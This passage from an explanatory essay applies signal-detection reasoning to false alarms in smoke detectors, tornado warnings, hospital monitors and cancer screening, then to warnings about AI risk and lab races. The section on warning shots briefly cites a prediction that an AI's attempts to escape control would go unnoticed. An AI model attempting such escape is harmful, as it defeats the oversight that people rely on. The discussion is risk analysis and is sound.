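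Better sensing should help more than any of this. The current standard from UL, a US safety organisation, requires a smoke alarm to detect both smouldering and flaming polyurethane foam, which is used in modern sofas, and to stay silent until the smoke from broiling hamburgers reaches a set density. Meeting the standard therefore requires a higher d′, not just a different threshold. In *Performance of New Smoke Alarms and Aerosol Measurements*, Mensch, Veley and Cleary (2024) tested the new alarms with other food. They cooked ten dishes in a mock kitchen, in 120 tests, beneath four new models and six older ones. The older models detect smoke by its effect on an electric current (ionization), by the light it scatters (photoelectric), or both.

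| Type of alarm | Tests that set it off, range hood off | Range hood on |
|---|---|---|
| New standard | 31% | 8% |
| Older, ionization | 43% | 9% |
| Older, photoelectric | 12% | 8% |
| Older, both sensors | 21% | 12% |

Mensch and colleagues concluded that the new alarms were "not clearly superior" at ignoring cooking. Turning on the range hood prevented far more false alarms than switching to a new alarm. But the researchers measured only false alarms, and an earlier study had found that probably no older model would pass all the new tests. The new alarms may therefore detect more fires for about the same number of false alarms. That would be a real gain in d′, though people would not notice it while cooking.

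The older photoelectric alarms do best in the table, but Warmack, Wise and Wolf (2012), in *Home Smoke Alarms*, note that this type generally responds more slowly to flaming fires. That delay matters more than it used to because furniture now burns faster, which cut the time to escape a flaming fire from about 17 minutes in 1975 to about 3 in 2008. Warmack and colleagues recommended adding carbon monoxide and heat sensors and using a cheap processor to combine the readings, which could reduce false alarms without delaying real ones.

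### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings are the best-studied test of the cry-wolf effect because forecasters record them and their outcomes, although the results conflict. According to a student paper by Barnes, 75% of the US National Weather Service's warnings in 2008 were false alarms, a share that had hardly changed in twenty years. As with the willow tits' calls, this share gives only a lower limit on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the threshold is well set, a miss must be at least three times as bad, which few people would dispute. In 2017, *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that forecasters were missing more tornadoes as they tried to balance detection, lead time and false alarms.

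The strongest evidence of harm comes from casualties. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that similar tornadoes hurt more people in places where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the local share went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. These effects are large, and they concern actual casualties rather than what people say they would do. But false alarms were not randomly assigned to places. Where storms are hard to forecast, the true warnings may also be later or vaguer, and a statistical model can adjust only for measured differences.

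People in places with many false alarms apparently don't know it, though we would expect them to if false alarms kill by eroding trust. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed residents for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015) and found no relation between a county's actual false-alarm share and what people there believed it to be. People also disagreed widely about what a false alarm is. Officially, a warning is correct if a tornado touches down anywhere in the area it covers while it is in force. People who shelter while a tornado crosses an empty field fifteen miles away may well call that a false alarm, but they may not call it one if they see a funnel cloud that never reaches the ground.

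Even so, Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with a higher actual share of false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. This supports the casualty study but makes the mechanism harder to understand. People may learn from experience without being able to estimate how often alarms are false. Or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that affects both the forecasts and the response.

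A larger project found no such problem. *Cry Wolf Effect?* reports four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and concludes that fears of a complacent public may be overblown. Residents overestimated the accuracy of tornado warnings, and again their estimates were unrelated to the local record. Those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take protective action, the reverse of a cry-wolf effect. Perhaps people who take tornadoes seriously both shelter more and remember more false alarms. If so, the correlation would not be evidence that false alarms do no damage.

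An experiment can separate these possibilities because the experimenter decides who gets the false alarms. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Treatment used part of their budget, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. A computer gave them advice, with far more false alarms for some groups than for others. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions. At very low rates, the computer presumably failed to warn of too many freezing nights. Reducing the false alarm rate slightly made no significant difference.

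The cry-wolf effect therefore looks real, but cutting a warning system's share of false alarms from 75% to 70% would probably gain little trust. It could lose a good deal of trust if the cut came from a higher threshold for issuing warnings, since people also notice tornadoes that nobody warned them about. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) rightly treats both kinds of error as possible threats to credibility. Simmons and Sutter similarly concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties either by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes or by detecting fewer tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

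### Hospital monitors and rare cancers

Hospital staff hear many false alarms. In 2014 Barbara Drew and colleagues counted more than 2.5 million alarms in a month from the monitors on 77 intensive-care beds. They checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false. A year later Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that the nurses responded more slowly the more needless alarms they had heard in the previous two hours. Doctors and nurses call this alarm fatigue. Some of it may be good judgement, since a nurse who knows that a patient's sensor keeps slipping has reason not to run, but a slow response is dangerous if that patient's heart does stop.

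A related problem, the low-prevalence effect, arises when people search for targets themselves instead of responding to an alarm. Searchers such as airport screeners and radiologists miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which cutting the proportion of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised misses from 7% to 30%. When targets are rare, searchers give up sooner on each image and require stronger evidence before reporting a target, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) stays about the same.

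A stricter threshold is right for rare targets, but people don't seem to relax it enough when a miss would do great harm. Suppose Wolfe's searchers also raised false alarms on 7% of the empty images when targets were common. Their d′ would then be about 3, and missing 30% of the rare targets would mean they required a likelihood ratio of about 17 before reporting a target. Minimizing total errors would require a ratio of 99, so these searchers acted as if a miss were about six times as bad as a false alarm. That weighting may be adequate in a laboratory task. The two radiologists in Swets and colleagues' example used thresholds that implied a miss was 19 and 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

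Kunar and colleagues used false feedback to try to shift people's threshold for reporting a cancer. They gave 60 volunteers with no medical training 500 mammograms each, 4% of which contained a cancer. After each block, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%. This group then missed fewer cancers than a group given no feedback, but raised more false alarms. The two groups' ability to tell cancers from normal mammograms (d′) did not differ detectably. Telling another group that it was doing slightly better than average changed nothing. In a second experiment, people who were falsely told they were doing badly on both misses and false alarms raised more false alarms and did not miss fewer cancers.

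So frightening people can move them along the curve, but it doesn't make them better at telling targets from non-targets. Asking volunteers to sign a pledge to do their best reduced misses in a search for letters but not in mammograms. Stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce missed cancers, which suggests that volunteers had given too little weight to the consequences of a miss. Professional radiologists hardly need that reminder, yet clinical studies find the low-prevalence effect in them too.

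### Choosing a warning system

People also have trouble judging the quality of an alarm before they rely on it. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) told laboratory participants how likely a bad event was and measured how much they would pay for warning signals with different rates of false alarms and misses. Participants paid less for worse signals, but they did not reduce the amount enough. They gave too little weight to false alarms when the event was unlikely and to misses when it was likely.

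Suppose danger is present 10% of the time. Raising the false-alarm rate by 10 percentage points then adds a false alarm in 9% of all cases, while raising the miss rate by 10 points adds a miss in only 1%. A buyer who treats the two changes as equally bad overlooks the fact that safe cases are nine times as common as dangerous ones. Ugarov and colleagues found that attitudes to risk and poor skill with Bayes' rule could not fully explain this pattern. It best matched what would happen if people did not distinguish between the two errors at all.

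If that holds outside the laboratory, a town may buy a sensitive siren for a rare danger without realising how often it will give a false alarm. When residents find out, their disappointment may do as much damage as the false alarms. Telling buyers how many false alarms to expect each year, instead of a rate, would at least make the trade-off clear.

### Unreliable callers

Other animals that rely on their neighbours' alarms face the same difficulty and solve it in different ways. In the 1980s Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth repeatedly played vervet monkeys a recording of one group member announcing a rival group that wasn't there. The listeners stopped reacting. They then also ignored a different call with much the same meaning from the same monkey, but still responded when another monkey gave it. Distrust of one kind of predator alarm didn't spread to another.

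False alarms can also make listeners more watchful. Daniel Blumstein and colleagues taught yellow-bellied marmots that one caller's alarms came with a stuffed badger and that another's came with nothing. Afterwards, the marmots spent more time looking around and less time feeding when they heard the unreliable caller. This makes sense if looking takes little effort and carries little risk, because a listener who can't rely on the call has to check for danger itself. Some people likewise go to the window when they hear a tornado siren, though looking can put them in danger if there is a tornado.

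In a group, a false alarm can also spread by copying, as in the flocks of birds described earlier. Ashkaan Fahimipour and colleagues filmed fish feeding on a coral reef and reported in 2023 that false alarms were common but seldom grew into mass flight. They attribute this to each fish reacting less strongly to sudden movements nearby when it has recently seen many of them. This keeps one startled fish from setting off the whole group, but it must also make a real shark harder to notice just after a run of false alarms. A vervet that discounts one caller avoids this problem because it still listens to the others.

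People who ignore every warning after too many false alarms, as a tired nurse may, miss the accurate warnings too. They do better if they can tell who gave each warning and what it was about, because they can then distrust one source, or warnings about one danger, without dismissing the rest.

### What keeps people responding

Stating the probability of an event tells people in advance how often to expect a false alarm. For example, a forecaster who gives a 25% chance of a tornado is accurate if one occurs on a quarter of those occasions, though the same forecaster would seem to have a bad record if each forecast just said "tornado warning". LeClerc and Joslyn tested the use of probabilities in their road-treatment experiments. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved people's decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice, which slightly lowering the false-alarm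 rate had not done. However, their participants had many trials with clear penalties, and most people encounter very few tornadoes, so the result may not carry over to tornado warnings.

By contrast, another experiment seems to favor warnings that sound certain. In *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), 152 volunteers searched mammograms with help from a computer that flagged 20 of the 30 cancers but also 90 of the 270 normal images. People missed fewer cancers when the computer's message was "Cancer Present" than when it was "Cancer Likely". They also missed fewer when it showed a message only for suspicious images instead of for every image.

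But only 20 of the 110 flagged images (18%) contained a cancer, so "likely" was also an exaggeration. The study compared a strong exaggeration with a weaker one, and nobody saw the true figure. A stronger message can reduce misses without anyone understanding the risk better, as with the engineer who announces a 50% risk for the dam. Patterson and Kunar also found that volunteers relied on the computer too much, and missed more cancers when it failed to flag them. Trusting an alarm's silence too much is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect and no less dangerous. An image without a flag still had a 5% chance of containing a cancer.

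Most people don't want to do arithmetic while a storm approaches, so a few levels of warning may work better for them than a percentage. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings*, consider product labels that have only one level. A shopper who sees such a label knows that the risk is above some cutoff, but can't tell whether it is just above or many times higher. The warning helps when it stops people who would be better off without the product, but it can also stop people who would be better off with it, such as someone who gives up all fish after a warning about mercury in some fish. For people who use the product anyway, the warning may only cause worry.

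Warning levels also help because people have different break-even probabilities. A family in a mobile home might sensibly leave at a 1% chance of a tornado, while a hospital that would have to move patients on ventilators might wait for 10%. No single siren threshold suits both. With two levels, the family can act on the lower and the hospital on the higher, and a false alarm at the lower level disturbs only those who had good reason to accept it. But each level must have a definite meaning, because officials who use the top level whenever they want attention effectively have only one level.

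In a 2000 review of twenty years of research on hazard warnings, John Sorensen concluded that false alarms need not reduce people's response to later warnings if people understand why the alarm was false. This is what Bayes' rule would suggest. A siren set off by a short circuit is evidence that the siren is unreliable, whereas a siren sounded for a storm that then weakens ten miles away is evidence that the forecasters were watching the right storm. Without an explanation, residents experience both as half an hour in the cellar with no tornado, so they can reasonably draw the same conclusion from each.

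Some alarms that people count as false do warn of danger. In a 2010 poll that Ahrens reports, only 5% of people whose smoke alarm had sounded in the past year said the most recent alarm had alerted them to a real fire, but 22% said it had warned them of something that could have become one. If someone takes a pan off the stove in time to prevent a fire, the incident never appears in fire statistics, and the alarm that prompted them usually counts as a nuisance alarm.

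## Why warnings are withheld or disbelieved

Some warnings never reach the public because experts risk their reputations by giving them. An expert who warns of a danger with a 5% chance of happening will look wrong 19 times out of 20, even if the 5% is exactly right.

The threshold rule applies to the expert too, but the expert's gains and losses differ from the public's. Suppose an expert would lose as much standing from a false alarm as they would gain from a true one, and nobody would ever learn that they had kept quiet. An expert who cared only about their standing would then have a break-even probability of 50%, however many lives were at stake, while the public's might be well below 1%.

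### Fear of blame

In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) measured this reluctance in ten studies with 5,342 participants. In the first, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risks who saw a 5% chance of a new virus within three years. The virus would kill millions unless society had a $10 billion vaccine, which would prevent all the harm. Participants could warn society and recommend the vaccine. All of them read that decision-makers would take the warning seriously, but half read that their names would be public and half that they would stay anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants whose names would be public were less willing to warn than the anonymous group (an average of 4.56 against 5.25) and more worried about blame (4.12 against 2.90).

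This should have been an easy decision. If two million people would die, and each life is worth the $10 million assumed earlier for smoke alarms, the vaccine is worth buying whenever the virus is more than 0.05% likely. The risk in the study was a hundred times that, yet people who had to put their names to the warning gave answers only a little above the middle of the scale.

Another study tested whether people are especially reluctant to warn of *unlikely* dangers. Its 539 American participants imagined that they were about to warn of a storm. For some, the storm was 1% likely but would kill 100 million people, and for the others it was 99% likely and would kill one million, so expected deaths were almost equal. They rated how willing they would be to pay a quarter of a month's income to give the warning anonymously. Average willingness was 3.67 for the unlikely storm and 3.24 for the likely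 one. Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity in both cases. In a similar study of 498 elected local officials in the United States, anonymity was again more attractive when the danger was unlikely, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

Caviola and colleagues also surveyed 500 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. These researchers worried more about being criticized for warning of an unlikely but severe risk from AI than for warning of a likely but moderate one (3.56 against 2.96), although the two risks were meant to be equally important to prepare for.

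The differences all point the same way, but most are modest, and everyone was imagining the situation. The AI researchers rated their fear of criticism but did not say whether it would keep them silent. The effect could be larger for real warners, who may have jobs and friendships at stake, or smaller, because they believe the danger is real.

People were more reluctant to warn when they were alone and when the risk was speculative, with no objective evidence to point to. Being alone is a problem because somebody has to speak first. Suppose five experts share a worry. The first would speak regardless, the second would speak once one colleague had, the third once two had, and so on. All five end up speaking, but if the first is away, none of them does. A public letter from five experts and complete silence can therefore reflect nearly the same opinions. The first to speak also tends to be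 the expert with the highest estimate of the risk.

The fear of blame is realistic. Participants thought a warning was less justified if the disaster did not happen, and so did a sample of judges and lawyers, whose job is to judge such things fairly. Warners got less blame and more trust if they had said how unlikely the danger was. So the engineer who says the dam has a 5% chance of failing avoids counting the consequences twice, and also has some protection from blame if the dam holds.

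Caviola and colleagues propose systems through which experts can warn anonymously. Their first study shows that people would say more under such a system, but participants were also promised that decision-makers would listen. Outside a study, an anonymous warning is easier to ignore. It would help to publish the expert's qualifications, estimate and reasoning and withhold only the name. Caviola has also suggested routinely asking experts to list every risk they see, however unlikely. This may work better than anonymity, because answering a routine question doesn't look like alarmism. The answers would also show which experts see nothing to worry about.

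### Reputation traps

Some subjects have such a bad reputation that researchers can damage their own just by looking into them. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, calls this a reputation trap. Huw Price, a philosopher, helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, partly to lend the university's reputation to the study of risks that other scientists thought "a bit flakey".

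Price's example is cold fusion. In 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at close to room temperature. Other laboratories failed to replicate the result, and the field came to be regarded as pseudoscience. Price thinks the reasoning since then has been circular. Scientists ignore later positive results because they consider cold fusion pseudoscience, and they consider it pseudoscience because the early replications failed. He argues that investigating a dead end wastes some time and money, while missing a source of clean energy could be disastrous, so a claim like this deserves attention even if it is unlikely to be true. He suggests the slogan "High stakes/low bar", and a bar of 5%. He worries more that the same circular reasoning could lead scientists to ignore the first evidence of a catastrophic risk.

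Cold fusion is an awkward example for this argument. In 2015 Price expected it to be mainstream soon, and he had bet on it. In 2019 three physicists judged that neither of the developers he had backed had produced evidence that made the effect more likely than not. A team funded by Google also looked for excess heat and found none. Price replies that we should judge a dismissal by what was at stake, just as we blame a reckless driver who hits nobody. He also notes that in 2004 a third of the 18 reviewers on a US government panel found the evidence at least somewhat convincing, so a 5% threshold was not absurd.

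That is a good argument for investigating a claim once, but it weakens after repeated failures. If a claim starts with a 5% chance of being true, and each search has an even chance of detecting a real effect, three failed searches lower the probability to about 0.7%. There are also many fringe claims, and Price accepts that far more of them fail than succeed. As with Nesse's fire hydrants, the burden of a precaution depends on how often we take it.

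One of his remedies, which would take very little effort, is for scientists to stop using words like "crank" and "crackpot". Critics who use them attack a person's standing instead of the argument. They can still say that the evidence is poor.

### Keeping score

People now accuse anyone whose warning didn't come true of crying wolf, although the boy in the fable was lying. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, objected to this usage in 2026. She argued that if losing the flock is 100 times as bad as a warning, then up to 99 false alarms are worth accepting to stop one attack. This is the same 1% threshold as in the walker example. People had asked her whether AI safety researchers had cried wolf about some earlier GPT model. She knew of nobody who had, but she thought that hurrying to deny it wrongly implied that a single false alarm would have been shameful.

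One reader replied that the neighbours have a stake in the decision too. They don't own the sheep, so a lost flock may be only ten times as bad for them as a wasted run up the hill. By the same arithmetic, they should accept nine false alarms for each wolf, and they will stop coming long before the shepherd wants to stop calling. If each alarm has a 5% chance of being a wolf, the shepherd benefits from calling even though a neighbour who comes can expect to lose by it. The shepherd could pay the neighbour for the trouble, or be tempted to exaggerate the chance of a wolf. Another reader thought it can make sense to save one's credibility for later as long as people overreact to false alarms, but that it would be better to get them to stop overreacting.

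*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Woods, 2022) describes villagers who take every stated probability as a promise. When no wolf comes, they decide the boy is an alarmist, and they have dropped their precautions by the time one does come. As a remedy, Grace proposes keeping detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them properly.

Suppose someone has given 20 independent warnings and no disaster followed any of them. How much this counts against the warner depends on the probability of disaster they gave each time.

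| Probability stated each time | Chance of 20 quiet outcomes if it was right |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 50% | about 1 in a million |

Twenty false alarms in a row are only weak evidence against a warner who put the risk of disaster at 5% each time. That record is about 2.5 times as likely under the estimate of a sceptic who said 0.5%. A listener who trusted the two equally at the start should now put the next risk at about 1.8%. If responding is worthwhile at any risk above 1%, that listener should keep responding until there have been about 45 quiet outcomes in a row. A single disaster would be 10 times as likely under the warner's estimate, which is enough to cancel about 50 quiet outcomes. If the warner had said 50% each time, just five quiet outcomes would be about 31 times as likely under the sceptic's estimate.

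This only works if the warnings are independent. If all 20 rest on one theory, so that either every disaster happens or none does, the absence of disasters favours the sceptic by only 1.05 to 1. Repeating one warning every year for 20 years doesn't give the public 20 independent tests of it.

Successful precautions also make it hard to tell whether a warning was right. If people respond to every warning and the response always works, no disaster follows whether the warner or the sceptic was right, so a prevented disaster looks exactly like a false alarm. This happens when someone takes a pan off the stove in time. To judge the warning fairly, someone has to find out whether the danger was real. An engineer can inspect a dam for cracks once the reservoir is low, but many precautions leave nothing to inspect.

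### Waiting for a fire alarm

If objective evidence makes it easier to warn, people worried about a speculative danger may wait for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of AI, thinks they will wait too long. His *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. If students in groups of three had acted as they did alone, at least one would have reported it in 98% of groups, but this happened in only three groups out of eight. Students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the time.

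Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so people act calm while they check how others react, and they see only other people acting calm. Smoke seeping under a door is a more reliable sign of fire than a ringing alarm. But when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish.

He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, will have no such signal. People can always explain away an achievement by saying that the task was easier than it looked, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. We can't rely on experts to know when AGI is near, either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years off, and he flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years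 before he ran one. So anyone who waits for undeniable signs before worrying will start too late.

Grace (2021) agrees that embarrassment suppresses caution but doubts almost everything claimed about fire alarms. People often ignore real ones. In a televised rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed put while an alarm rang, though the researchers never published the result, so it is closer to an anecdote. When alarms do get people out, she thinks it is usually for reasons other than relief from embarrassment: the noise is unbearable, the university will be angry if they stay, or they were asleep and hadn't noticed the smoke. An alarm also lets nervous people cite something other than their own fear, but other evidence can do that too.

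Her main objection is that concern usually grows without any decisive signal. One person asks if anyone else can smell something, another agrees, and a third goes to look. Scientists' worries about the ozone layer and about recombinant DNA grew roughly like this. She also questions whether the groups in the smoke experiment were biased, since people who see that others are calm have some evidence that things are fine. Finally, she points out that people build fire alarms, and could build one for AI by choosing measurable warning signs in advance and agreeing what to do when each appears.

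The two accounts lead to different advice. Yudkowsky tells people to act on the smoke they can already see, while Grace tells them to keep reading the evidence and correct for their own embarrassment.

Yudkowsky has since added that small early warnings can make matters worse. *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, argues that alarming behaviour first appears in weak systems that threaten nobody, which "inoculates" researchers against concern. (Blake Lemoine was a Google engineer who said in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient.) Another page, *Will there be warning shots?*, predicts that an AI's slightly better attempt to escape "won't be news". Small warnings might therefore increase concern, as Grace expects, or reduce it.

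By the autumn of 2026, each of them had been partly right. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were telling the United Nations and the public that their own systems could be dangerous, whereas Yudkowsky had predicted that prestigious heads of AI laboratories would be writing articles against worrying about extinction almost until the end. Concern had become respectable where he thought it never would, but it had not become common knowledge. President Trump called the talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and much of the argument was about why the companies were giving these warnings.

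### Does danger sell?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a widely read post saying that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, replies that the warning can be both sincere and a sales pitch. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and saying that AI could end civilisation suggests that it can also handle everyday work. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction was again pushing aside present harms such as the military use of AI (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). The companies replied that Anthropic had been asking for regulation for years and that OpenAI had recently paused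 the training of its most advanced models.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives three reasons for thinking that all versions of this charge are plainly false. First, he argues that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey by Grace and others of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Some of those who warn have risked their own money, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who put $2 million in shares at risk when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Second, Alexander argues that company leaders held these views before they had companies. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was debating how to handle the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology. Third,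 Alexander argues that the alleged plots would be very stupid ones for a company to attempt.

He could have said more about Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. If talk of danger helps sell AI, LeCun has a commercial reason to say the opposite.

These arguments work well against the claim that the warnings are a pretence, but Serazio doesn't need that claim. He says the fear helps sales "intentional or not", which could be true even if the warnings are sincere and the danger is real. A warning counts as evidence of danger only if it is more likely when there is danger than when there isn't. If a company would warn in either case, because warnings attract investors, we learn nothing from its warning. But the profit motive is no evidence that the danger is small either, so we should go back to whatever we thought before.

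A resignation that loses someone millions is better evidence, because few people would do it without believing what they say, but it shows only that they are sincere. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, the political scientist David Karpf (2026) accepts that the warnings are sincere but sees no reason to agree with them. He says that practically the whole AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalists, a movement centred on Silicon Valley. If he is right, a dozen resignations may reflect one shared outlook, just as the 20 warnings rest on a single theory. This is a stronger objection than the marketing charge. The survey partly answers it, since most academics who present papers at AI conferences don't belong to any such movement, but they may have little more evidence than anyone else.

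People who dismiss the warnings also have motives. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) reports that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated were promoting many of the attacks on people who warn about it. He acknowledges that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings. Since both sides have money behind them, we can't judge how dangerous AI is by asking who profits.

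### Warnings between rivals

Rival laboratories are even more suspicious of warnings. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found serious security flaws in widely used software, and the head of OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) analyses the effects of such suspicion. In its model, two laboratories each have a private system for detecting danger. Each must decide whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The first result is a "hysteresis trap", in which both laboratories set their thresholds for action too high because they fear falling behind, so even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action.

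Hysteresis means that the point at which something changes depends on where it started. A simplified example, with numbers chosen for illustration, shows this in a race between two laboratories. Suppose that a disaster would do 100 units of harm to each laboratory, and that a joint pause would prevent it at a loss of 1 unit each. They should then pause together whenever a disaster is more than 1% likely. But a laboratory that pauses alone loses 10 units by falling behind and only halves the risk, so if both are racing, neither will stop first unless the probability is above 20%. If both have already paused, neither will start again unless the probability falls below 2%. So at 10%, the same evidence would leave both laboratories doing whatever they were already doing, whether pausing or racing. If racing alone also won a lead worth 10 units, even an agreed pause would break down below 22%.

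Governments can get into the same position. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that when AI companies asked for a slowdown in September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." More evidence of danger would not overcome that objection unless it also changed what he expected China to do.

The model's second result is that a laboratory that discloses evidence selectively, to make the danger look worse, weakens its rival's trust in all the evidence it shares. Suppose the rival thinks a disaster is 5% likely, then hears of a test result that has a 50% chance of occurring if the danger is real and a 5% chance if it isn't. That should raise its estimate to 34%, enough to make it stop even alone in the example above. But suppose the rival suspects that the other laboratory ran ten such tests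 and reported the worst. Even without any danger, ten tests would produce at least one alarming result 40% of the time, so the estimate rises to only about 12% and the rival keeps racing. Suspicion is enough to cause this, even without proof of cheating, which is why the paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival can come close to verifying the evidence for itself.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a limited disaster would change little by itself in a winner-takes-all race, although some people hope it would make everyone take the risk seriously because it would be hard to dismiss as exaggeration. The disaster might even speed up the race if the competitors rated their own chances above their rivals'. It would help if it were bad enough for governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for the harm they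 cause.

Even a verified warning can backfire. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can prove it has found a dangerous capability. Its warning lets defenders repair the weakness, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival that believes the warning may infer that it is falling behind and speed up. Laboratories with a valuable lead lose the most when this happens, so they stay silent more often. In Ding's numerical illustration, advanced laboratories publish 18% of their dangerous findings, other laboratories publish 28%, and the rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings.

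The charge that laboratories' warnings are marketing matters even if the warnings are sincere. In the model, a laboratory whose only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too will warn only when the resulting repairs reduce that risk more than a faster race increases it, so voluntary warnings make everyone safer. With outside rewards such as publicity and subsidies, that is no longer guaranteed. A modest reward can still help by prompting warnings that laboratories would otherwise withhold, but a large enough one leads them to issue warnings that raise the risk of an accident.

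Ding finds that when there is a confidential channel to the defenders alongside public warnings, the share of public warnings that make the rival speed up falls from 61% to 8%, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. But a rival that never sees the confidential report doesn't learn of the danger, so it has no new reason to agree to a pause.

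## How many false alarms about AI are worth accepting

No single rate of false alarms is right for AI, because some responses to the same evidence cause far greater losses than others. A researcher can publish a warning in an afternoon, while stopping work on more capable models would hold back new medicines and a large part of the economy. As with Nesse's impala, the break-even probability for each response is the loss it causes divided by the harm it averts when the danger is real.

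### A ladder of responses

Suppose an AI disaster would do 10,000 units of harm, and society has three possible responses. Each response itself does the same amount of harm whether or not the danger is real. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Response | Cost | Share of the loss it averts | Break-even probability | False alarms worth accepting per true one, at the margin | Break-even if the loss is 100,000 |
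|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1 | 1% | 1% | 99 | 0.1% |
| Safeguard | 50 | 20% | 2.5% | 39 | 0.25% |
| Halt | 2,000 | 50% | 40% | 1.5 | 4% |

A halt gains 3,000 units if the danger is real and loses 2,000 if it isn't, so three false alarms cancel the gain from two true ones.

At a 10% chance of disaster, the warning gains 9 units on average and the safeguard 150, while the halt loses 1,500. Someone who believes in a 10% risk can therefore demand strict safeguards and oppose a halt without contradicting themselves. If the disaster would do 100,000 units of harm, the halt gains 3,000 at the same 10%. So two people can agree on how likely a disaster is and still disagree about halting, because they disagree about how bad it would be. (That disagreement gets harder to settle when the loss has no clear upper limit.)

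How well the response works matters as much as how bad the disaster is, but people argue about it less. If the halt averted 25% of the original loss instead of 50%, it would break even at an 80% chance of disaster. If it averted less than 20%, it would not be worthwhile even if disaster were certain. One response can also change the value of another. Once the safeguard is in place, only 8,000 units of the loss remain, and a halt that averts half of that breaks even at a 50% chance of disaster.

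The warning looks so worthwhile partly because its cost of 1 leaves out the cost of what people do in response. If it averts 1% of the loss by making the safeguard 5 percentage points more likely, it adds 5% of the safeguard's cost, or 2.5 units, and breaks even at a probability of 3.5%. If it averts the same 1% by making a halt 2 points more likely, it adds 40 units and breaks even at 41%. These added costs matter less when listeners weigh the evidence themselves, because people who hear "3%" would then install the safeguard but not call a halt.

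### Judging the next alarm

Environmental scientists had a similar argument more than twenty years ago, when critics accused them of raising too many false alarms. In *False alarm over environmental false alarms*, Pacala and colleagues (2003) replied that scientists were if anything too slow to warn, because the health benefits far exceeded the costs of cleaning up. They judged the system by the marginal alarm, the extra one that a slightly lower threshold would set off. By that test, the threshold should keep falling until the next alarm costs as much as it is expected to save.

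The costs and benefits of additional alarms can differ greatly from those of the overall record. Suppose an agency raises 10 alarms, of which 5 are true. Responding to an alarm costs 10 units, and responding to a true one saves 1,000. A lower threshold adds 50 alarms, of which 1 is true. The false-alarm share rises from 50% to 90%, which critics will call poor judgement, but the extra alarms cost 500 and save 1,000. Lowering the threshold again adds 200 alarms, of which 1 is true, so the agency spends 2,000 to save 1,000. It could still defend its record, because all 260 alarms together cost 2,600 and save 7,000. Large total benefits, like those from cleaner air and water, therefore suggest but don't prove that more alarms would be worth accepting.

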